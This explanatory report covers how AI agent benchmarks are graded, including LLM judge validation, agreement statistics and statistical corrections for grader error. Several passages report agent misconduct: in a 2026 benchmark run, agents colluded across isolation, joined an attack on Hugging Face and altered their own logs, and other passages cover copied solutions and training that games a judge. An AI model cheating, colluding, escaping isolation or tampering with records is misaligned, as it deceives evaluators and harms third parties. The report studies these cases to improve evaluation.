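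The most elaborate known case of agents cheating happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a piece of software and retrieves a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

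The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand the grader, not to steal an answer key. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct strings without attacking the software, but they believed the grader would read their trajectories and reject a string obtained this way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check, so the simpler form of cheating would have counted as success. A high score on ExploitGym could therefore have come from agents that exploited none of the software.

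### Reading trajectories and counting the cheats

Even a better test may not distinguish a copied repair from one the agent wrote itself, because the two can be identical. Reviewers can detect the copying in the trajectory, which includes the search that found the repair. In the 2025 comparison with manual review, METR noticed that several agents had found the original human repair online. It excluded those runs, then checked every other run on the same tasks and found a few more cases.

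Automated review of a model's reasoning catches some kinds of cheating better than others. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes experiments in which models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in order to use a clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. Simple shortcuts that need no reasoning are harder to catch, and so are memorized answers, unless the model mentions where it remembers them from.

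The trajectory may also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, agents researched how to edit or delete their own records, and about 7% of the trajectories METR examined contained small alterations. The investigators had more than a thousand very long trajectories and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Keeping the log on a system the agent can't change helps, as does comparing it with independent records of what the agent did.

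Once evaluators have found cheating, they must decide how to score it. Suppose the library agent makes one attempt at each of the 100 tasks and passes 46, but the trajectories show that it cheated on six of those. Its score is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 46% if they count as successes, and 43% (40 of 94) if the evaluators discard them. The 40% score measures how often the agent did the work as instructed, but it may understate what the agent could do, because the agent might have solved some of the six tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs assumes that those six tasks were no harder for the agent than the rest, which is doubtful if agents tend to cheat when they are stuck.

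This choice changed GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon more than 20-fold:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's suite has so few long tasks that, after discarding the runs in which the model cheated, METR had no data for several of the most informative ones. It doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's ability. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of competing models. To get a usable time horizon from the suite, evaluators would have to close the loopholes and run the long tasks again.

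## Testing a language-model judge against experts

Even a benchmark without loopholes needs a way to grade work that no program can check, such as a legal memo that cites the right statute but applies it badly. Experts can judge such work, but slowly. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, on which experts took over an hour on average to grade one comparison. A model judge is faster and cheaper, but evaluators have to check its verdicts against experts' verdicts before relying on them.

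### What the judge sees and returns

The simplest judges answer one yes-or-no question at a time. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, 2026) give the judge the task, a log of the conversation and tool calls, and one short requirement, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge returns 1 if the agent met the requirement and 0 if not. They run it several times on each requirement and take the majority verdict. The method suits many benchmarks because the judge doesn't need access to the system the agent worked on, but this also means the judge can't check anything outside the log, such as the contents of a saved file mentioned in it.

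Other judges use more evidence or return more detailed results. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that also inspects the files an agent leaves behind. The judge in BenGER, a German law benchmark, compares an exam answer with a reference solution and scores it on ten aspects, for a total of up to 100 marks. GDPval's automated grader compares a model's work with a professional's and returns a win, a loss or a tie. A validation result applies to the tested combination of model, prompt, evidence and scale, because changing any of them can change the verdicts.

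### A validation study, step by step

1. Sample real outputs from the agents that the judge will grade, including weak and strong agents and work of every quality. A sample with few successes says little about whether the judge can recognize one.
2. Have several experts grade each output separately, using the judge's rubric, without knowing which agent produced it or what the judge decided.
3. Measure how well the experts agree with each other.
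4. Run the judge on the same outputs, which nobody should have used to write its prompt, and compare its verdicts with the experts' for each type of criterion and each agent.
5. Read the disagreements to see whether the judge, an expert or the rubric was at fault.
6. Repeat the study when the judge, its prompt or the agents change.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for RuVerBench, their benchmark for testing language-model judges. Hired annotators and an internal group separately labelled 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, and the researchers rechecked every pair on which the two groups disagreed. The labelling took about 500 hours.

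Expert graders are hard to blind completely. GDPval's developers removed model names from the filenames but left the files' contents unchanged. Outputs from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes, and Grok's sometimes included its name, so experts could still have guessed which model they were grading.

### What the agreement statistics measure

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass or fail 200 research reports, and almost all the reports are bad:

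| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 9 | 179 | 188 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The usual statistics give very different impressions of this judge:

| Statistic | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of outputs that get the same verdict from both | 180/200 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that the expert also passed | 1/12 = 8% |
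| Recall (the same as sensitivity) | Share of the expert's passes that the judge also passed | 1/10 = 10% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.09 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.04 |

Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The expert passes 5% of the reports and the judge passes 6%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.3% of the reports and both would fail 89.3%, so c is 0.896. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.04. A judge that failed every report without reading it would agree with the expert 95% of the time.

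The two groups of RuVerBench annotators also agreed on about 90% of their labels, but their kappa was 0.81. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was only about 50% here because 54% of the final labels were passes.

Kappa can differ between benchmarks even when the judge is equally accurate on both. A judge that recognizes 90% of successes and 90% of failures has a kappa of 0.80 if half the outputs succeed, but only 0.43 if 5% do. Publishing the whole table of verdicts therefore helps.

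For numerical grades, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between the answers. Suppose differences between answers contribute 60 to the variance, differences in graders' strictness contribute 10, and everything else contributes 30. The intraclass correlation is 60/100, or 0.60, for one grader, and 60 / (60 + 40/3), or 0.82, for the average of three. An ordinary correlation ignores consistent strictness, so it would be 1 for a judge that always gave ten points less than an expert, while this form of the intraclass correlation would be below 1.

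### Whether a judge can replace a grader

None of these statistics has an obvious pass mark. PaperBench's judge achieved an F1 of 0.83, which is hard to interpret without knowing what a second expert would have scored. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose comparing the judge with each human grader in turn, using the remaining graders as the reference.

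Suppose three lawyers and a language-model judge each pass or fail 100 memos. To compare the judge with Anna, one of the lawyers, the test checks which of them agrees better with the other two lawyers on each memo. The judge does better on 15 memos, Anna does better on 20, and they tie on 65. If ties count for both, the judge does at least as well as Anna on 80% of the memos, and Anna does at least as well as the judge on 85%.

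The judge can win despite this 5-point gap because the test includes an allowance, ε, for its being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the graders are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors below an ε of 0.2, so the judge wins against Anna, but it is less than one standard error below an ε of 0.1, which is not enough to win. The same comparison is repeated for the other two lawyers, with a correction for the number of comparisons, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half the graders.

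A pass therefore means the judge is a reasonable substitute for an expert given its price, though it may be less accurate. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three graders and 50 to 100 items. They tested six models on ten sets of human labels, and on nine sets at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour criteria but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

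The test requires the same people to grade all the items, which is often impractical when each item takes an hour. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the humans' agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge included may fall no lower than 0.56.

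Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs (35%). With the best prompting technique for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%), though choosing the best of several techniques on the same data would inflate that figure.

### Exam answers in German law

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the alternative annotator test to a language-model judge of legal reasoning. The test used 45 answers to 15 exam-style cases. People wrote 15 of the answers alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Each answer received three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers and a fourth review from the person who had created the case.

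The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did well on the usual measures. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of the blind reviews, and its kappa for passing or failing an answer was 0.60. On a typical answer, its mark differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100. The highest and lowest of the three reviews differed by 23.9 points on average. If the reviewers' marks follow a bell curve, that spread implies a fourth reviewer would differ from the average by about 13 points, so the judge was probably at least as close as another person would have been.

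The alternative annotator test gave a less clear result. With the case creator's mark as the reference, the judge won against three of the five reviewers on human-written answers and passed. On model-written answers it won against none. A benchmark consists of model-written answers, so a judge tested only on human work could fail at its actual job. (Nagl and colleagues call the allowance of 0.2 they used here stricter than the 0.15 they used in other comparisons, but a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass.)

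The contrast may be partly due to small samples. Each reviewer graded on average only nine of the 15 model-written answers, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100, which makes it hard for any judge to beat a reviewer. The judge's correlation with reviewers also fell, from 0.76 on human-written answers to 0.64 on model-written ones, but with only 15 answers the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse on model-written answers, which makes a real drop more likely, although all six were tested on the same small set. The pass is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the share of reviewers the judge would beat runs from 15% to 95%.

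### Checking criteria for research and coding agents

RuVerBench is large enough to measure accuracy more precisely. It has 1,615 criteria for research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens and 843 for coding trajectories averaging about 49,400. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judge models and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Agents met 83% of the coding criteria, so a judge that passed every one would have a raw accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

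| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The best model judges are about as accurate as the human graders, although the comparison somewhat favours the humans. When the two human groups agreed, their verdict became the final label, so if both made the same mistake, they were scored as correct and a judge that got it right was scored as wrong.

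RuVerBench is also easier to grade than some real benchmarks because its developers removed criteria that needed subjective judgement, outside information or several decisions at once. The coding results are based on only 145 unmet criteria, so small differences in how well judges detect failures are uncertain.

The three judges in the table made mostly different mistakes. On average, two judges' errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding trajectories, which suggests that a vote among different models could remove many errors. Repeated votes by one model helped less. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and further votes couldn't correct mistakes the model made every time. Asking about several criteria at once saves money, but every judge tested became less accurate with four or five coding criteria per request, often by more than ten points.

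### GDPval's grader and other published figures

GDPval's automated grader had 65.7% agreement with human experts, compared with 70.8% agreement among the experts themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win count as 50% agreement.

The 5-point gap looks small partly because this measure is lenient. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, and 60% if experts called a fifth of the comparisons ties. The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. Some needed internet access, and others needed a programming language other than Python. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

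Both agreement figures were highest for weaker models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. A grader tested on older agents may therefore agree with experts less often when it grades newer, stronger ones.

Benchmark papers often publish higher agreement figures, but many of these figures do not measure a judge's agreement with experts. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of four model judges, but the judges could all share the same errors. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service-style agents, reports how consistent one judge's scores were when it scored the same conversations three times.

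| Source | Agreement | Who agreed with whom | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Kappa 0.81 | Two groups of human annotators | 2,458 verdicts |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 95.9% within one point out of five | Two experts rating the quality of tasks and criteria | 5,133 pairs of ratings |
| *GAUGE* | Intraclass correlation 0.87 | One judge with itself | 48 conversations |
| Nagl and colleagues | Kappa 0.60 | A judge with the average of three reviewers | 45 answers |
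| Patwardhan and colleagues | 65.7% | A judge with professionals | 208 tasks |

The 95.9% is high partly because both experts gave average ratings of about 4.5 out of 5. Two people who give only fours and fives will always be within one point of each other, even if they choose at random.

### Known biases

**Favouring its own family.** A judge may give high marks to models from its own developer because it is biased or because their work is better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse the two. A fairer test has judges from different families grade the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, did this and found that judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Judges favoured their own model's answers about as much with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26).

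The bias also affects the grading of agents. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested agents on customer complaints and found that each of four judges most strongly preferred agents from its own model family. *GAUGE* found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave agents higher scores on a seven-point scale than GPT-5.5 did, and that the gap was 0.75 points larger for agents based on Claude. Opus may score Claude agents too high, GPT-5.5 may score them too low, or both. The two judges' rankings of the agents still had a correlation of 0.92, so the bias distorted the scores more than the order.

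Judges may favor their own outputs because they prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that the judge found equally predictable. On a coding benchmark, the measure of self-preference was still 1.48 times as high for the judge's own outputs as for others'. On HealthBench, the ratio was only 1.03. The coding ratio was higher, at 1.88, for outputs that the judge recognized as its own.

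*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two other known biases. Judges tend to rate longer answers higher regardless of quality, and they often rate assertive answers higher even when these are wrong. Judges do not always reward length, though. In BenGER, a judge gave some answers of more than 2,000 words at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth.

Evaluators can measure length bias directly by checking whether the judge's marks exceed the experts' by more on longer answers. Nagl and colleagues used this method to test whether their judge favoured answers that repeat the reference solution's wording, and found that it gave such answers less credit than the human reviewers did.

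Confident claims are a particular problem with agents, which often announce that they have finished. RuVerBench's annotators had to judge what the agent did, not what it said it would do. For example, a plan to run the tests did not count as running them.

Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. Judges passed a criterion after finding evidence for only part of it, or failed one because they had added a requirement of their own. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding but was one of the lenient judges on research reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding.

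Telling a judge to be strict can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the model. On a subset of the coding criteria, an instruction to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points. Evaluators need to test such an instruction on the judge they plan to use.

### From single criteria to the whole task

A judge that is accurate on single criteria can still be unreliable about whole tasks. In SkillForgeBench, agents met 70% to 86% of the criteria for the finished work, but met all of them on only 13% to 41% of tasks. An audited sample of 100 tasks had 771 of these criteria, about eight per task.

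Suppose a judge gets each verdict right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. An attempt that meets all eight criteria will then pass only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), while one that misses a single criterion will pass about 3% of the time. If agents really completed 60% of tasks, the benchmark would report about 40%. The errors distort the average share of criteria met much less, because wrong passes partly offset wrong failures.

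A judge can match the experts' average mark and still disagree with them about individual answers. The average mark from BenGER's judge differed from the blind reviewers' average by only 0.01 points, but on a typical answer the judge was off by 10.8 points. That is good enough for comparing large groups of answers but not for deciding whether a particular answer passes.

A judge can also apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still disagree with an expert about the work as a whole. Experts who grade GDPval often consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and the rubric may leave some of these out.

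### When the experts disagree

In some fields, experts differ so much that no single expert's grade can be treated as correct. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average. A language-model judge that gave exactly the same grades as one of them would disagree with many of the others.

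A very good judge can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. Suppose every GDPval comparison has one right answer, nobody calls a tie, and experts make independent mistakes. Two experts who agree 70.8% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71), and a perfect grader would agree with them about 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the automated grader's 65.7% agreement with experts means that it is right about 74% of the time. The grader would then be about 8 points less accurate than the experts, although the gap in agreement is only 5 points.

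The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. If an expert missed something in a long trajectory, rechecking the evidence can resolve it, as it did for RuVerBench. If the criterion is vague, the rubric needs rewriting. If experts vary in their marks, averaging several of them gives a steadier reference. In BenGER, the averaged reviews had an intraclass correlation of 0.84. If each average covers three reviewers, that implies about 0.64 for a single reviewer.

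Some graders disagree because they hold different standards, and adding more graders will not resolve this. The benchmark then has to specify whose standard counts or report how many experts would accept the work. METR took a similar approach when it had maintainers review repairs that their projects had already merged, then used the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate as the baseline for judging AI-written code.

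Disagreement among human graders also affects what it means for a judge to pass a replacement test. Calderon and colleagues found that judges rarely pass when human graders are inconsistent, because the remaining graders are too noisy a reference. AltRA-Test checks whether a judge preserves what the human graders' verdicts have in common, so its result means little if they have almost nothing in common. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using it only where agreement is at least 0.2 on their scale. They also note that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the graders. If that minority is, for example, the only tax specialists on a panel of lawyers, the judge needs a separate test against them.

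## Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Evaluators can use expert labels to measure how often a grader is wrong, then estimate what the score would have been without those errors. Epidemiologists do the same with medical tests that miss some infections and report others that aren't there.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share T of its attempts. The grader passes a share of these successes equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly passes a share of the failures equal to 1 − specificity. The pass rate that evaluators observe is the sum of the two:

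observed rate = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − T)

Solving for T gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*:

T = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen developed this correction for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

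If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, an observed score of 21% corrects to 0.11 / 0.80, or 13.75%, and an observed score of 60% corrects to 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. The first raw score is too high because most attempts failed, so the grader had more chances to pass bad work than to fail good work. The second is too low because most attempts succeeded. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate, T, is 50%. If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.70, they cancel out at 75%, and the raw score overstates the success rate of any agent below that level.

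The correction needs sensitivity and specificity separately, but papers often summarize a judge by its F1 score, as PaperBench does. Suppose two judges each grade 100 successes and 100 failures. One passes 90 of the successes and 27 of the failures, while the other passes 75 and 6. Both have an F1 of 0.83. If each judge passes 30% of the attempts on a benchmark, the corrected success rate is about 5% for the first judge and 35% for the second.

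F1 ignores the failures that a judge correctly identifies, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. Like kappa, it also depends on how many successes the labelled set contains.

### When success is rare

When a capability first appears, nearly every attempt fails, so even a low rate of wrong passes can produce most of the score. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 2% of the time and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. True successes contribute 1.8 points to the score and failures contribute 9.8, for a total of 11.6%, so about 84% of the passes are false. An agent that succeeds twice as often would score only 13.2%, and one that never succeeds would score 10%.

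A more specific judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for those error rates lowers an observed score of 5% to 2.1% but leaves an observed 20% at 20%.

### Why the corrected figure is less precise

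Suppose the judge passes 21% of 1,000 attempts, each at a different task. An interval that allows only for luck in those attempts runs from 18.5% to 23.5%, which excludes the true rate of 13.75%. A corrected interval also has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which evaluators estimate from a limited number of expert labels. The variance of the corrected rate is

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

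Here P is the observed rate in n attempts, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. If experts label another 200 randomly chosen attempts, about 172 will be failures and 28 successes. The corrected 95% interval then runs from about 8% to 20%.

Uncertainty about specificity accounts for almost two-thirds of this variance, so running the judge on more attempts would help little, but labelling more failures would help more. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example in which a rapid test gave an HIV prevalence of 5.3% in a group of pregnant women. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

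The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, tested graders on 153 numerical tasks that a data-analysis agent had attempted. One of the researchers read every transcript and found 72 correct answers, or 47%. A program that took the last number in the agent's output as the agent's answer passed 19. The grading pipeline passed 70 when a language model helped it find the intended answer. Neither method passed any of the 81 wrong answers.

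Correcting either score with its grader's observed error rates must give 47%, because the labels come from the same tasks. But a grader that wrongly passed none of 81 failures could have a false-pass rate of up to about 3.7%. At that rate, the corrected score would be 45% for the second grader and 38% for the first.

The experts' labels can also provide an estimate by themselves. In the earlier example, the success rate among the 200 labelled attempts would have a margin of error of ±4.8 points, compared with ±6.1 for the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. A condition derived by Lee and colleagues implies that, even with unlimited judge grades, using a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is more precise than using the experts' labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If sensitivity and specificity are both below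 about 0.85, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is never more precise.

### Combining judge grades with a random sample of expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same data more efficiently. It starts with the judge's average grade on the many unlabelled attempts and subtracts the judge's average error on a small labelled sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for a mean:

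estimate = (1/N) Σ judge grade − (1/n) Σ (judge grade − expert grade)

The first sum covers N unlabelled attempts and the second covers n labelled ones. Suppose the judge passes 21% of 1,000 unlabelled attempts. On 200 labelled attempts, it passes 45 (22.5%) and experts pass 29 (14.5%). The judge's pass rate on the labelled attempts is 8 points too high, so we subtract 8 points from 21% to get an estimate of 13%. This is lower than the experts' 14.5% because the judge passed a larger share of the labelled attempts than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled attempts were slightly better.

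The variance of this estimate is the variance of the judge's errors divided by n, plus the variance of the judge's grades divided by N. If the judge is accurate, its errors vary much less than the expert grades, and the interval is narrower than one based on the expert grades alone.

A version called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled attempts − judge's average on labelled attempts)

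Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The table shows typical margins of error for an agent with a true success rate of 13.75%, when the estimate uses 1,000 judge grades and 200 random expert labels. The best λ here is about 0.48.

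| Method | 95% margin of error (points) | Centred on the true rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | ±2.5 | No, about 7 points too high |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.1 | Yes |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 | Yes |
| Expert labels only | ±4.8 | Yes |
| PPI++ | ±3.8 | Yes |

Getting ±3.8 points from expert labels alone would take about 320 labels, so the judge saves roughly 120. A weak judge saves far fewer. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used two model judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three rivals, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. A simple interval from the labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges saved little or no human work.

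Prediction-powered inference also works for grades on a scale, such as PaperBench's weighted totals, while the Rogan–Gladen formula above is only for pass/fail grades. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) introduces a free software library for the method, including versions for clustered data, which suit benchmarks with several attempts at each task.

### Unequal errors and reversed rankings

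If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent, its errors shrink the differences between agents' scores but don't change their expected order. Collot and colleagues show that each difference is multiplied by J, so a true lead of 5 points appears as 4 when J is 0.8.

If a judge's error rates differ between two agents, the worse agent can get the higher score. Suppose agent A truly succeeds 40% of the time and agent B 35%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for A but only 0.80 for B, perhaps because B's failed reports are more polished. The expected scores are then 39% for A and 44.5% for B.

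| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 35% |
| Successes passed | 0.90 × 40 = 36 points | 0.90 × 35 = 31.5 points |
| Failures passed | 0.05 × 60 = 3 points | 0.20 × 65 = 13 points |
| Observed score | 39% | 44.5% |

Correcting each agent's score with its own error rates recovers the true rates, 40% for A and 35% for B. Using the average specificity, 0.875, for both agents gives about 34% for A and 41% for B, which increases B's false lead from 5.5 points to 7.

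Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
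| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ ranked the models correctly, and it still exaggerated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference, but applying the same error rates to both models can mislead even when that interval includes zero. The interval included zero on maths questions, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a statistically clear lead of 8.9 points when the models were almost tied.

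Prediction-powered inference can also go wrong when the labeled attempts come from another agent. Suppose an older agent succeeded 40% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90. The judge would have passed 42% of that agent's attempts, overstating its success rate by 2 points. Subtracting 2 points from a new agent's 21% pass rate gives 19%, although the true rate is 13.75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is correct here because it uses the judge's error rates, which are the same for both agents.

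Correcting a score can give an impossible result, which shows that the error rates don't fit the score. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, for example, an observed score of 8% becomes −2.5%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) report in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common and can arise from sampling luck as well as from labels that don't represent the work being graded. Rounding these estimates up to zero would hide the mismatch.

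The error rates also have to describe the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that a judge had found about a fifth of the kinds of fault in a company's AI agent, but that figure could not properly correct a fault rate per turn of conversation. Likewise, a judge's accuracy on single rubric criteria cannot directly correct the share of whole tasks that an agent completed. In one batch, the judge in *Catching One in Five* reported no faults, although human reviewers confirmed 23, and the formula could not recover any of them.

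### When the experts are wrong

These methods estimate the pass rate the experts would have given, which may differ from the true success rate. Suppose an agent truly succeeds 10% of the time, and an expert and a judge each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, with independent errors. The expert would pass 18% of the attempts. Measured against the expert's labels, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 0.50, and correcting its score would give 18% instead of 10%.

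If evaluators know the expert's error rates, they can correct for those too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the method, which assumes that the expert's and judge's errors are independent once the true result is known. That assumption is doubtful when both are likely to miss the same subtle mistake in a persuasive report. Correcting for expert error also requires a more accurate reference, such as a longer review by several experts.

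### Agents trained to please the judge

Training an agent to pass a judge's checks can change the judge's error rates. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems, rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct. After training, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. It passed 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%.

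Before training, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right accuracy, 21%. Applying the same error rates after training gives 92%. Evaluators would need new labels from the trained model, and even then the correction would be very imprecise, because J had fallen from 0.31 to 0.06.

Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer with little reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time before training, and the judge's pass rate ended up only about 9 points above the true accuracy. A judge can't wrongly pass more answers than the model gets wrong, so it can overstate accuracy most when few answers are correct.

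A panel of three judge models from different families still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers, even though it passed an answer only if all three agreed. Similar inflation appeared without any training when a judge chose the best of several answers, as some scaffolds do.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's worked much better and cut the share of wrong answers it passed from 72% to about 1%. This is practical for school maths problems, which the judge can usually solve, but much harder for a research report that took an agent hours to produce.

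## From a score to a claim about autonomous work

A corrected score describes how often an agent succeeded on a benchmark's tasks, but most readers want to know about work outside the benchmark. They can use the score to *rule in* a capability, concluding that the agent can do some kind of work without help, or to *rule out* a capability, concluding that it can't. A company that wants to hand its bug reports to an agent needs to rule a capability in, while a developer that wants to show its new model can't take over AI research needs to rule one out.

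### What each conclusion requires

To rule in the ability to repair the library's software, three things must be true:

1. The attempts that passed really succeeded.
2. The agent did the work itself, without copying or memorizing answers or tampering with the grader.
3. The tasks are hard in the same ways as the real work.

Ruling the ability out depends on four other premises:

1. The scaffold let the model use the ability it has.
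2. The budget was large enough that scores had levelled off.
3. The grader would have passed good work.
4. The model was trying to succeed.

Failure must also be evidence that the agent lacks the ability in question. It isn't if experts fail too, as they mostly did on PaperBench's Result Match criteria.

The table matches each kind of error to the premise it breaks.

| Error | Example | Premise it breaks |
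|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests | Ruling in: the successes were real |
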